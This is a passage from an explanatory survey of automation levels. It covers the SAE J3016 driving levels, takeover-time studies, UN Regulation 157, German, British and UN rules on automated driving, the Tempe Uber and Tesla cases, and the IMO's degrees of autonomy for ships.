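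The operating limits, or "operational design domain", may include road types, weather, speed, time of day and a geographical boundary. In principle they are independent of who does what, but SAE acknowledges that its scale "collapses these two axes into a single set of levels" for simplicity. In SAE's example, airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 system that handles mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is much harder to build. SAE therefore describes the levels as nominal rather than ordinal, meaning that the numbers are only names and a higher level is not necessarily better or more sophisticated. An accurate description of a feature at Levels 1 to 4 needs both its level and its operating limits.

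### Five questions and three features

The standard assigns levels by five criteria, which work as questions in a fixed order:

1. Does the feature steer or control the speed on a sustained basis? If it does neither, it is at Level 0.
2. Does it do both at the same time? If not, it is at Level 1.
3. Does it also handle all of the event detection and response? If not, it is at Level 2.
4. Does it also perform the fallback every time, without relying on a person? If not, it is at Level 3.
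5. Does it work only within set operating limits? If so, it is at Level 4, and otherwise at Level 5.

Adaptive cruise control holds a chosen speed and slows down to keep its distance from the car ahead. It is at Level 1 because it controls the speed while the driver steers. Ordinary cruise control holds the speed whatever is ahead. SAE puts it at Level 0 because sustained control has to include responding to external events, but NHTSA used to put it at Level 1.

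A motorway traffic-jam system is harder to assign to a level. Suppose it steers, brakes, accelerates and responds to everything around it in slow, dense traffic, then reaches a crash scene it can't get past. If it prompts the person in the driver's seat to take over, it is at Level 3. It stays at Level 3 even if it can usually park itself on the hard shoulder, because a bridge may not have one. If it could reach a safe state every time without help, it would be at Level 4, and the person could sleep.

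At Level 3, the person doesn't have to watch the road but must be receptive to a request to take over, much as people notice a fire alarm without listening for it. The system keeps driving for "at least several seconds" after the request. SAE gives no other figure for takeover time, and the German group had also left the length of a sufficient warning to further research. The European space standard, by contrast, requires each mission to specify how many hours people may take to react.

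A robotaxi that serves one city district without a driver passes the first four questions if it can always bring itself to a safe stop. It works only inside the district, so it is at Level 4. Better software won't move it to Level 5 while it is confined to the district, because Level 5 means driving wherever and whenever a typically skilled person reasonably could in that part of the world. SAE allows one exception, for a car that could drive abroad but has to stay in its own country for legal or business reasons. It also notes that manufacturers sometimes set operating limits for business reasons at Levels 3 and 4. The five questions therefore don't clearly settle the level of a taxi whose software could handle the whole country but whose owner runs it in only one city.

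### What a level describes

A level describes the feature in use, not the car. SAE's example is a single car with adaptive cruise control at Level 1, a motorway assistant at Level 2, a traffic-jam system at Level 3 and automated valet parking at Level 4. With all of these switched off, the car is at Level 0. "A Level 4 car" could therefore be one that drives itself all day or one that only parks itself. SAE advises against "automated vehicle" and "autonomous vehicle" for much the same reason, and recommends longer phrases that distinguish the equipment a car has from the equipment it is using.

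The level also records the roles the designer intended for the person and the system, regardless of what either does. A person who falls asleep while a Level 3 system drives is still supposed to take over. A Level 5 system remains Level 5 when it meets a road it can't handle, and a Level 4 design remains Level 4 when a company tests it with a safety driver supervising. NHTSA seems to have graded vehicles by how they were currently operated instead. Its 2013 press release gave the Google car as an example of Level 3, at a time when the agency knew of no prototype that could use public roads without a driver ready to step in.

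SAE states that manufacturers assign levels and nobody measures them, because no complete set of tests could establish a feature's level. This makes the scale usable before a product exists, but it also makes a level a claim by an interested party that a poor safety record cannot refute. Wendling expected liability risk and complaints from competitors to deter companies from selling a Level 2 feature as Level 3. She also rejected the marketing term "Level 2-Plus", because the person in the driver's seat either has to pay attention or does not.

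Emergency braking doesn't raise a car's level, even though it may save a life, because it acts only for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged. A car with excellent emergency braking and a car with none can both be at Level 0. Warning systems don't count either, so the leak-finder in the undersea example, which does all the looking but takes no action, would be at Level 0 on the road. When a system at Level 3 or above is driving, emergency braking is part of its driving rather than a separate feature.

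The German group classed as full automation a device that takes over and stops the car when the driver loses consciousness. On SAE's scale, by contrast, a Level 2 car that brakes to a halt when its driver stops responding remains at Level 2.

Remote driving never raises a car's level, so an empty car can be at almost any level. A car that someone steers from an office is at Level 0. A car that parks itself is at Level 2 if the owner stands beside it, holds down a button on the key and watches for obstacles.

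Relying on a remote driver can also lower a car's level. Wendling described a driverless car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle, which it can pass only by crossing into the opposite lane. If a person at the operations centre steers the car round with a joystick, it is at Level 3. It is at Level 4 if the person only sends it an instruction, which SAE calls remote assistance, because the car still does all the driving.

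The two are hard to tell apart. In another of SAE's examples, a campus delivery vehicle breaks down and parks itself at the roadside, and a remote driver then brings it back to the yard. The vehicle remains at Level 4, presumably because it had completed its own fallback before the remote driver took over. Engineers could reasonably disagree about whether a car waiting behind a parked van has completed a fallback or is still in the middle of one.

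### Whether the scale encodes liability

People often summarize the road scale as sorting cars by who pays after a crash, and its origins support this up to a point. SAE took most of its levels from a report with "legal consequences" in the title, and it wants the standard to be useful to lawyers and people who draft laws. The roles the standard assigns to people in the car (driver, fallback-ready user, passenger) also look usable in court.

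But the German report shows that the categories fit the law only loosely. Under German law the keeper, who runs the vehicle at their own expense, is liable for its operational risk, whether the cause is a driving error or a technical defect. Gasser and colleagues found that this would hold at every degree of automation. The driver is also liable after a crash unless they can disprove fault. Gasser and colleagues saw no change to this rule for partial automation, since the driver has to watch the road anyway. They thought the presumption of fault was less apt for high and full automation, but they kept it because a driver could still rebut it by proving that the system had been in control. They expected no relevant change to the principles of compulsory insurance, provided that policies covered the new systems.

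The German traffic code divided the categories at the same point. Assisted driving and partial automation complied with it, but high and full automation did not, because they let drivers stop paying attention. The group doubted that assisted driving needed a separate category for legal purposes. So of the four boundaries between the five German categories, only the one between partial and high automation marked a change in drivers' duties and liability. Vehicle approval regulations, which did not follow these categories, required automatic steering to switch off above 12 km/h, and so ruled out even partial automation on a motorway.

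SAE's additions moved the scale further from the law. The six levels give the person in the car only three roles: driver at Levels 0 to 2, fallback-ready user at Level 3 and passenger at Levels 4 and 5. Levels 1 and 2 differ in how many controls the system operates, and Levels 4 and 5 differ in where and when it can drive. SAE calls the levels "technical rather than legal" and warns that words such as "driver" may mean something else in law. It also discourages the word "control" because engineers and lawyers use it so differently, citing Smith's paper *Engineers and Lawyers Should Speak the Same Robot Language*. The citation shows that the committee had lawyers in mind as readers, but SAE uses it to support keeping the two vocabularies separate.

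In two hypothetical crashes, a Level 3 traffic-jam system drives into a stationary lorry. In the first, the system never detected the lorry and gave no warning. In the second, it issued a takeover request ten seconds before the crash, but the person in the driver's seat was asleep. In both, Level 3 means that the person did not have to watch the road but did have to respond to a takeover request. That is useful to a court, but the court also needs the system's log and a rule about who bears the loss. On the German analysis, the keeper would be liable in both cases, while the driver would have a good defence only in the first.

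The scale therefore classifies vehicles by who is responsible for performing the driving, and its most important boundary is the point at which a person may stop paying attention. German traffic law may be one source of that boundary, but it can't be the only one. NHTSA drew its line between Levels 2 and 3 at the same place without relying on German law, and engineers have a separate reason to draw it there. Wendling described full event detection and response as technically harder than steering and speed control.

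### Revisions since 2014

The levels have hardly changed since the first edition, although the text around them has grown from 12 pages to 41. SAE International's *J3016 201609* (2016) kept the original names, numbers and functional distinctions and clarified what the scale covered. A 2018 revision added terms and corrected errors. The April 2021 edition, the first that SAE wrote jointly with ISO, added remote driving and remote assistance, and for the first time allowed a driverless vehicle to be at Level 3, with its fallback-ready user elsewhere. In *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community*, Eley, King and colleagues (2024) describe how J3016's scope gradually widened from technical vocabulary to human roles, and then to fleets and their support centres.

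The 2021 text was still in force in late 2026. The British standards body BSI lists its ISO version, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), as current but under review. Work on a replacement began on 8 August 2023, according to the German standards body's project page, DIN's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, which lists the replacement under a committee draft number. Other committees still use the 2021 edition. ISO's *Road vehicles*, a working draft on judging the safety record of automated driving systems after their release, uses the 2021 definition of such systems.

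## What happened when law and carmakers used the road levels

Level 3, where the car drives but a person must take over on request, has given lawmakers and carmakers the most trouble. J3016 gives no exact time limit for taking over, so regulators had to set one, which meant finding out how quickly people respond.

### How long people take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. In a typical experiment, a person sat in a driving simulator, often doing another task, while the simulated car drove itself. When an alarm went off or a hazard appeared, the researchers timed how long the person took to brake, steer or press a button. The 520 group averages from these experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds.

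Part of that spread reflects how much time people had. The slowest group got a 60-second countdown and used about 20 seconds of it. In experiments that compared long and short warnings, the long warning added an average of 1.35 seconds to the takeover. People with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seats first, so a slow takeover isn't necessarily a bad one.

Some of the other differences are more worrying:

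| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device, against not holding one | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed, against alert with no other task | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic, against an empty road | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task, against no task | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover, against the first | −1.00 s |
| Audible alarm, against a purely visual one | −1.41 s |

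The figures for closed eyes, traffic and audible alarms come from five or fewer experiments each. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model in which the effects multiply. For someone doing a hands-free visual task who hears an alarm in an urgent situation, the model predicts 2.15 seconds. Holding a device multiplies this by 1.26 and the presence of other road users by 1.20, which together give about 3.25 seconds.

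Even the 3.25-second figure probably makes real drivers look better than they are. Only five of the 129 experiments used a real car. Most participants faced more than one takeover, and practice made them faster. The researchers left people who failed to respond at all out of the average. The timing also stops when the person touches the controls, and several experiments found fast responses that were dangerous because people braked or swerved too hard. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes depend on the slowest responses rather than the average, and that nobody should use their results to set a safe warning period.

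### Ten seconds in Regulation 157

Regulators still had to set a speed limit. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves on motorway-type roads, which have no pedestrians or cyclists and a barrier between the two directions. It originally limited these cars to 60 km/h. The version that took effect in January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h (UN, 2023).

When the system can't continue, it asks the driver to take over and keeps driving in the meantime. It must make the warning more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still hasn't responded, the car begins to stop itself, but no sooner than ten seconds after the first request. With its hazard lights on, it heads for the hard shoulder if it can change lanes, and otherwise stops in its lane.

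Ten seconds is almost four times the average in the experiments. It is also consistent with two earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues summarise. One found that less than seven seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver, and the other found that ten was adequate. Ten seconds seems reasonable for someone who is awake and has heard the alarm, but the evidence can't show that it is enough for nearly everyone.

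The exact length of the warning matters less because the car can stop itself. At 130 km/h a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds, and braking to a halt at the regulation's normal limit of 4 m/s² takes another 163 metres. For something the system knows about in advance, such as the motorway exit, it has to issue its request at least 520 metres ahead so that the car can stop in time, unless the car slows down during the warning. If something unexpected appears, the system has to brake or swerve by itself. After a severe failure, however, the car may start to stop at once, which may give the driver the least time to take over even though the car may no longer be able to meet the regulation's other requirements.

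The system also has to check that the driver is available by looking for at least two signs, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds. If it doesn't find them, it gives a warning, and at most 15 seconds later it asks the driver to take over. A driver who nods off could therefore sleep for 45 seconds before the request, and the car would wait another ten seconds before starting to stop. The car's built-in screens must stop showing films or games as soon as the request begins. The car can't control a phone in the driver's hand, although holding a device caused one of the longest delays in the experiments.

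### When nobody responds

The 2016 edition of J3016 was much vaguer about a driver who ignores the request to take over. Inagaki (2018), in *何のための自動運転？ 誰のための自動運転？* ("What is automated driving for, and for whom?"), presented a criticism he had worked out with Thomas Sheridan, co-author of the 1978 list. In that edition, a Level 3 system disengages "an appropriate time" after its request. Taken literally, this means the system asks the driver to take over within a set time and then switches off, whether or not anyone is driving. At 120 km/h, the car would travel 333 metres during a ten-second warning, and if the driver had not responded by then, nobody would be controlling it.

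Inagaki and Sheridan used the old ten levels to design alternatives. In the version based on level 5, the system gives up control only after confirming that the driver has taken over. Otherwise, it keeps control and tries to reach a safe state. In the version based on level 6, the driver can refuse the request to take over, in which case the car stops itself, but the system still switches off if the driver doesn't respond. In a third version, based on an extra level Inagaki calls 6.5, the system announces that it is about to switch off and does so almost immediately.

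To compare them, let p be the probability that the driver takes over, a the benefit when the driver does, b the benefit when the car handles the situation, and c the harm when nobody is in control.

- Literal Level 3: pa − (1 − p)c
- Level-5 version: pa + (1 − p)b

The second is better by (1 − p)(b + c). With p = 0.98, the design affects two drivers in every hundred. The level-5 version is best whenever some drivers fail to respond and a car that tries to stop is better than one nobody controls. The level-6 version came second, the literal version third and the level-6.5 version last.

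Inagaki concluded from this that Level 3 was not a sensible target and that the scale had lost a level. In the 2014 edition, Level 4 meant a car that asks its driver to take over but can cope if the driver doesn't respond. In 2016, Level 4 came to mean a car that never relies on the driver to respond. Inagaki wanted either to restore the old category between Levels 3 and 4 or to include it in Level 3.

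J3016 permits such a stop but does not require it, and SAE International's June 2018 edition did not add the missing level.

The algebra is hard to dispute, but it rules out only a literal reading of the definition, not every car sold as Level 3. Regulation 157 already requires something very close to the level-5 version. While asking the driver to take over, the system may hand over control only to someone who is operating the controls with a hand on the wheel, or who is holding the wheel and paying attention. Otherwise it stops the car. Such a car still falls short of Level 4 because it depends on an available driver and might not stop properly after a severe failure. "Level 3" covers both this car and one that simply switches off, so readers can't tell from the label which kind a car is.

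### Who is responsible in Germany and Britain

In 2017 an amendment to Germany's Road Traffic Act made high automation legal. The person who switches the system on is still legally the driver but may turn away from the road. They must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system signals them to, or when it is obvious that the system can no longer be used as intended. The amendment also doubled the maximum compensation for deaths and injuries to €10 million and required cars to record whether the person or the system was driving.

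A second amendment, in 2021, allowed vehicles without a driver in approved operating areas. A "technical supervisor" replaces the driver, and can be somewhere else and doesn't have to watch continuously. The supervisor can approve a manoeuvre the vehicle proposes, or shut the vehicle down. The vehicle must be able to reach a safe state without help, and its keeper has to insure the supervisor's liability as well.

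Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 defines legal roles instead of numbered levels. A vehicle qualifies as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in case they need to intervene immediately. An "authorised self-driving entity", usually the carmaker or software developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. A "user-in-charge" sits within reach of the controls and is immune from prosecution for the driving while the system is engaged. A licensed operator is responsible for journeys with no user-in-charge. The government plans to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

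British and German law would treat the stationary-lorry crashes described earlier differently. If the system gave no warning, the British user-in-charge would not face prosecution for the driving, while the German driver would have a good defence. If the system gave ten seconds' warning to someone asleep, the German driver would have broken the duty to stay alert. The British user-in-charge is immune until the transition period ends, so the outcome depends on its length. The sleeper would be legally driving when the car hit the lorry if the period were eight seconds, but still immune if it were twelve.

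A separate, earlier British law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation for the victim. The insurer pays first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The government lists the vehicles to which this applies. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* covers that list separately from approval under Regulation 157, so a carmaker can't assume that technical approval settles a car's legal status.

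### The global rules of 2026

In June 2026 the UN's forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems in general. A system must drive at least as well as a competent human. The manufacturer must have an audited safety process, provide evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and continue monitoring after the vehicle goes on sale. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States among the supporters.

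The rules divide driving features into two types, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by a vehicle-security company. ADSF-1 features need a person who can take over, and ADSF-2 features do not. The division roughly matches the ones that Germany and Britain had already made:

| Rules | Someone must be ready to take over | Nobody has to be ready |
|---|---|---|
| J3016 | Level 3 | Levels 4 and 5 |
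| Germany | the driver (2017) | keeper and technical supervisor (2021) |
| Britain | user-in-charge | licensed operator |
| UN, 2026 | ADSF-1 | ADSF-2 |

The match isn't exact, since a British user-in-charge could also sit in a Level 4 car. But lawmakers in all three cases distinguished people who have a duty to respond from people who don't, and none needed to separate Level 4 from Level 5.

The UN rules also cover the case that worried Inagaki, in which the person fails to respond. An ADSF-1 feature then has to bring the vehicle to a controlled state by itself. The details are less settled. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to remove explanation for para. 7.3.1.14* (2026) summarises a working paper from that April, in which experts recommended deleting an explanation because they had not fully explored how the two types' fallbacks would differ.

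Adoption did not put the rules into force everywhere. They take the form of two instruments with the same technical content. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals and, according to GlobalAutoRegs, covers vehicles including cars, buses and lorries. UN News expected the new rules to take effect about a month after the vote, but the UN (2026) issued a formal notice only on 30 July, with a procedure for countries to object or decline to apply the regulation. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the other instrument, a global technical regulation, takes effect through each country's own rulemaking. The United States will need to use that route.

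American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and no federal agency approves a Level 3 system before sale. NHTSA does use the levels in its 2021 standing order, which requires companies to report certain crashes and treats Level 2 systems separately from those at Levels 3 to 5. States decide who may use such systems on their roads. Nevada and California accepted Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot in 2023, so an owner using it could legally look away from the road in Nevada but had to watch the road again after crossing into Utah.

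Few people have bought a Level 3 car. Honda leased 100 of them in Japan from 2021. Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022, for use at up to 60 km/h and later 95 km/h, and BMW followed with its own system in 2024. In January 2026, after weak demand and high costs, Mercedes-Benz left Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class and concentrated on a more capable Level 2 system. A feature that drives only on certain motorways, and may require the driver to take over at ten seconds' notice, is evidently hard to sell at a high price.

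### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. J3016 assigns levels by design intent, and Uber was developing the car to run without a driver, so it counts as Level 4. But Rafaela Vasquez, who was in the driver's seat, had to watch the road constantly and step in when necessary, which is what a driver does at Level 2.

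The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never predicted her path correctly. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving and relied on the supervisor to prevent a crash when the software couldn't. Vasquez was looking down at a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

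The 5.6 seconds would have been about twice the average takeover time in the simulator experiments. But most of those participants got an alarm, and Vasquez heard one only 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. She had to notice the danger unaided, after many trips on which nothing had happened. Laboratory research also found that more automation tends to go with worse recovery from a breakdown, though it was clear without that research that a person watching television could not supervise a car.

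The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's weak safety procedures and poor oversight of its supervisors among the contributing factors. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months before the crash. It later installed equipment to detect inattentive supervisors, according to *Unsafe At Any Level*, an opinion article by researchers who study how people work with automation.

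In March 2019 a county attorney found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but in 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez, the car's supervisor, for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation. A court could not have used the car's automation level to decide whom to blame, because the level described the product Uber hoped to build. The case depended on what Uber had asked Vasquez to do and what she did instead.

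### Tesla's Level 2

Walter Huang died five days after Herzberg, when his Tesla Model X hit a motorway barrier in Mountain View, California. Tesla said the crash could have happened only if Huang was not paying attention despite the car's warnings. This is a natural defence at Level 2, because the driver is responsible for everything the system misses.

*Unsafe At Any Level* argues that the crash was foreseeable from nearly seventy years of research. People are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and Level 2 automates what it can and leaves them the rest. It also requires drivers to judge when the system can't handle a situation, although much of what the system does is hidden from them. On this view, carmakers sell drivers "the fantasy of being a passenger at times" and hold them fully liable throughout. The research on how people monitor machines is solid, but J3016 imposes no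 design requirements, and nothing in it stops a carmaker from tracking a Level 2 driver's eyes. The problem with the standard is more that it gives a car with good driver monitoring the same number as a car with none.

In California, companies testing vehicles at Levels 3 to 5 on public roads needed a permit and had to file reports, but companies with Level 2 systems did not. In 2020 Tesla told the state's Department of Motor Vehicles that its feature for driving on city streets was Level 2 and would remain so in the final release. Meanwhile, its chief executive, Elon Musk, was promising the public full autonomy. J3016 bases a level on the manufacturer's design intent, so officials had little basis in the standard for contradicting Tesla. They accepted its position at first, then announced in early 2022 that they would reconsider.

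Federal regulators had more freedom to act, because they can order a recall if a product is defective, whatever its level. NHTSA therefore never had to show that Autopilot was really at Level 3. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars after the agency concluded that Autopilot's controls might not prevent drivers from misusing it. The following April, the agency linked foreseeable misuse to at least 13 fatal crashes and opened another investigation into whether the recall had worked.

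A Florida jury took a similar approach in August 2025, when it assigned Tesla one third of the responsibility for a fatal 2019 crash, even though the driver had been reaching for his phone. That December, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had marketed Autopilot and "Full Self-Driving" deceptively. The Level 2 classification had kept Tesla out of one permit scheme but did not protect it from product liability or advertising law.

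The UN has regulated driver assistance more directly. Its Regulation 171, which the UN identifies with SAE Level 2, sets minimum safety requirements for these systems. In countries that apply the regulation, a Level 2 label therefore brings obligations as well as exemptions.

### Replacing the numbers or keeping them

Stayton and Stilgoe (2020), in *It's Time to Rethink Levels of Automation for Self-Driving Vehicles*, argued that the numbers mislead the public and benefit developers. After three years of work with people in the industry, they thought the levels encouraged a belief in steady progress towards a car that needs no human help. Level 5 became the obvious goal, even though John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, doubted anyone would ever reach it. People who see a 3 and a 4 tend to assume the 4 is better, although J3016 describes its levels as names rather than ranks.

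Stayton and Stilgoe also complained that a level doesn't show the conditions a vehicle needs. Waymo's minivans on public roads in Arizona and the slow shuttles on their own track at Heathrow Airport were both at Level 4 but had little else in common. Trains have run automatically on London's Victoria line since 1968 because the railway keeps everything else off the track. Stayton and Stilgoe wanted new categories to describe roads, digital connections and other road users as well as the car, and to separate testing from ordinary use.

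J3016 already says to give the operating limits with the level, so this complaint is partly about people who leave them out. It is still reasonable, because a list of streets, speeds and weather conditions is too long to fit in a headline beside "Level 4".

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed defining modes of automation by the driver's job. PAVE's *A User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes* presents them as a complement to the SAE levels for public discussion. The modes are assistive, where a person drives with help; supervised, where the car steers but the person watches the road; automated, where the person may look away; and autonomous, where there is no human driver. Koopman adds a separate mode for testing, which would have described the Tempe car much better than Level 4 did. The modes don't specify how long someone has to respond or what the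 car does if they don't, so they would not have resolved Inagaki's objection.

Defenders of the levels can describe them just as plainly. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a page on NewlyPossible.org, explains that at Level 3 you will have to drive if prompted "in order to maintain safety". At Level 4, in a car you can drive, you may have to drive, but only to reach your destination. This wording is clearer than much of J3016 and keeps a distinction that Koopman's names make less obvious. The page also treats a level, together with its operating limits, as the developer's promise to the public.

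J3016 provides no way to enforce that promise. Under the British Act, a public authority decides whether a vehicle qualifies as self-driving, and a company commits an offence if it markets an unauthorised vehicle in a way likely to confuse drivers about whether the vehicle can drive itself.

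## Ships: from degrees that count crew to a code that allocates functions

Road law mostly concerns one person in the driver's seat. A merchant ship has a crew, and treaties specify what its members do, where some of them must be and who commands them. The preamble to the International Maritime Organization's (IMO) *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* acknowledges that these treaties assume a minimum number of people aboard. The IMO adopted the code in May 2026, eight years after it first sorted ships into four degrees of autonomy.

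### Rules that assume people aboard

The main treaty on ship safety is the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). It makes the flag state, the country that registers a ship, responsible for ensuring that the ship has enough qualified people. Each ship carries a minimum safe manning document, which lists the smallest crew it may sail with. Under IMO's principles, that minimum depends on the ship's level of automation, as well as its size, engines, voyages and many other factors, but the principles contain no scale for measuring automation.

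A second treaty, the STCW Convention of 1978, covers seafarers' training and watchkeeping. It requires the officer on watch to be physically present on the bridge or in a directly associated place such as the chartroom. The international collision regulations also require every vessel to keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing" at all times. In daylight and safe conditions, the officer may be the only lookout, so the rules allow a bridge with one person on it but not an empty one.

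A ship's master has powers that no car driver has. The UN law of the sea convention requires every ship to be in the charge of a qualified master, and SOLAS forbids the owner to prevent the master from making a decision the master considers necessary for safety. The master also has a duty to help people in distress. Isolation is probably a major reason for these powers, since for most of the history of shipping nobody ashore could send orders to a ship at sea. If so, gaps in communication shaped the crewing rules for ships as well as the European space standard.

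Engine rooms became an exception long before anyone proposed crewless ships. Since the 1980s, SOLAS has had special rules for engine rooms that engineers leave unattended for set periods, typically overnight. The bridge must be able to control the engine, and the ship needs fire detection, automatic shutdown for serious faults and an alarm system. If nobody deals with an alarm within a limited time, it sounds in the engineers' accommodation. The arrangement has to be as safe as having someone on watch in the engine room.

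Regulators did this without an autonomy scale. They set the conditions under which engineers could leave one function unattended and specified the equipment that would call them back. But the engineers were asleep a few decks away and could reach the engine in minutes. A ship with nobody aboard has no such fallback for any function.

### Four degrees and two variables

In 2017 IMO began to review its treaties to find out which rules would obstruct ships with small crews or none. The reviewers needed some hypothetical ships against which to test the rules, and in 2018 IMO's Maritime Safety Committee settled on four:

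1. Degree one is a ship with automated processes and decision support. Seafarers are aboard to operate and control its systems. Some operations may be automated and at times unsupervised, but the seafarers are ready to take control.
2. Degree two is a remotely controlled ship with seafarers aboard. Someone controls and operates it from another location, and the seafarers are available to take control and operate its systems.
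3. Degree three is a remotely controlled ship without seafarers aboard. Someone controls and operates it from another location.
4. Degree four is a fully autonomous ship. Its operating system can make decisions and determine actions by itself.

The committee did not intend the list as a ranking, and it noted that a ship could operate at more than one degree during a single voyage. The degrees combine two variables, which are easier to see in a grid:

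| Who decides | Seafarers aboard | Nobody aboard |
|---|---|---|
| People aboard | one | not possible |
| People elsewhere | two | three |
| The ship's software | one or four | four |

At degree two, control moves to another location, but the crew stays aboard. The crew leaves at degree three, while control remains at that other location, possibly with exactly the same software. A machine replaces the human decision-maker only at degree four, whose definition does not specify whether anyone is aboard.

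Suppose a cargo ship is crossing the North Sea at night. Software steers it and avoids other vessels, an operator in Bergen watches the screens, and two seafarers are asleep aboard with an alarm beside them. The ship could be classified as degree one because the seafarers can take control, as degree two if the operator counts as controlling it, or as degree four because the software can decide by itself.

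This ambiguity mattered less for the review than it would for a certificate. The reviewers had to look for rules that fail when nobody is aboard, such as one that tells someone to close a valve by hand, and rules that become doubtful when software makes the decisions, such as one that relies on the master's judgement. Either problem can occur without the other, and four test cases covered both reasonably well.

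### What the review found in 2021

For each treaty and each degree, the reviewers sorted the rules into four groups: those that would prevent the ship from operating, those that would allow it without change, those that would allow it but needed clarifying or left gaps, and those that did not apply. They then considered whether to interpret the existing rules, amend them or write new ones. The outcome appeared in 2021 as an annex to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 103rd session*.

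Many of the most urgent problems were about what ordinary words meant. It was unclear who the "master", the "crew" or the "responsible person" would be at degrees three and four, whether a remote operator was a seafarer, and what a control centre ashore had to be able to do. Other problems were more physical, because existing rules relied on people to fight fires, secure cargo, do maintenance and respond to alarms on the bridge.

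STCW, the treaty that sets standards of competence for seafarers, applies to those serving aboard ships, so on a strict reading it does not cover someone who steers a ship from an office. If the ship had no crew, the treaty's standards would not apply to the person in control, and nobody aboard could correct that person's mistakes.

Most of these problems come from the absence of a crew rather than from the software, since they already arise at degree three, where a qualified person may still be making every decision. This is good evidence that crewing rules shaped the maritime degrees, although IMO wrote this scale specifically to examine those rules.

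The committee concluded that a single new goal-based instrument would be better than amending each treaty separately. The later history comes from the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS, 2026), whose members check ships against technical rules. In April 2022, IMO's safety, legal and facilitation committees set up a joint group to work on the problems their reviews shared. In June 2023, the safety committee agreed on several working terms for the new code, including "operational envelope" and "modes of operation".

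For *Definitions of terminology of MASS and autonomous systems* (2024), IACS extracted passages from IMO documents, industry rules and an international vocabulary standard to see how each used a term. It justified every new term and argued for keeping ambiguous ones out of the draft.

### Two other ways to grade a ship

The IMO degrees were not the only maritime scale, or the first. In 2016 Lloyd's Register, a classification society, published seven levels in its guidance on autonomous ships:

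| Level | Who decides and acts |
|---|---|
| AL 0 | People do everything |
| AL 1 | People act, with advice from systems that use data from aboard |
| AL 2 | The same, but the data may also come from elsewhere |
| AL 3 | The system takes part in deciding and acting, with a person actively in the loop |
| AL 4 | The system decides and acts under supervision, and people can override high-impact decisions |
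| AL 5 | The system decides and acts, with rare supervision |
| AL 6 | The system decides and acts, with no supervision |

The table doesn't include the number of people aboard. A ship steered by hand from shore ranks near the bottom because a person still makes the decisions, whereas IMO would put it at degree three. Only the step from AL 1 to AL 2 concerns location, and it depends on where the data comes from, not where the crew is. From AL 4 upwards, the system does nearly the same work at each level while the human pays less attention, much as in the upper part of the 1978 undersea list.

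Lloyd's Register wrote its scale for designers who wanted approval for new equipment, while IMO used its scale to check old rules for hidden assumptions about people. Both worked in shipping under the same crewing rules, but only IMO defined its degrees partly by whether crew were aboard.

Ørnulf Jan Rødseth, a researcher at the Norwegian institute SINTEF, separated the two variables. In definitions he wrote with Håvard Nordahl for the Norwegian Forum for Autonomous Ships in 2017, one axis gives the degree of automation: decision support, automatic, constrained autonomous or fully autonomous. The other shows whether the ship has people on the bridge, a crew only elsewhere aboard, or no crew. The North Sea ship has an empty bridge and a crew aboard, and would probably be constrained autonomous. Software at that level can choose among solutions within fixed limits, such as a maximum distance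 from the planned track, but has to call a person if none of them works.

Rødseth and colleagues later added time. In *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope* (2022), they compare two quantities. The response deadline, T_DL, is how long the automation can keep the situation under control before it needs a person. The maximum response time, T_MR, is the longest that the person may need to reach the controls and understand what is happening. An operator can safely leave the controls as long as

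T_DL > T_MR

A ship travelling at 12 knots covers three nautical miles in 15 minutes. Suppose its sensors detect a stationary obstacle at that distance, the software can't decide how to pass it, and the ship needs five minutes to turn clear. An officer then has ten minutes to take over. If the officer needs eight minutes to wake up, reach the bridge and understand the situation, that is enough time. If fog reduces the detection distance to two nautical miles, the officer has only five minutes and will be three minutes too late.

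The same ship with the same software can therefore leave its bridge unattended on a clear night but not in fog. A fixed level would hide this difference. The method requires predicting both times, and it is harder to predict how quickly a person who has been asleep will take over than to predict a ship's turning circle. But it makes takeover time part of the definition of autonomy, which J3016 and the IMO degrees do not.

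### Six levels on the Rhine

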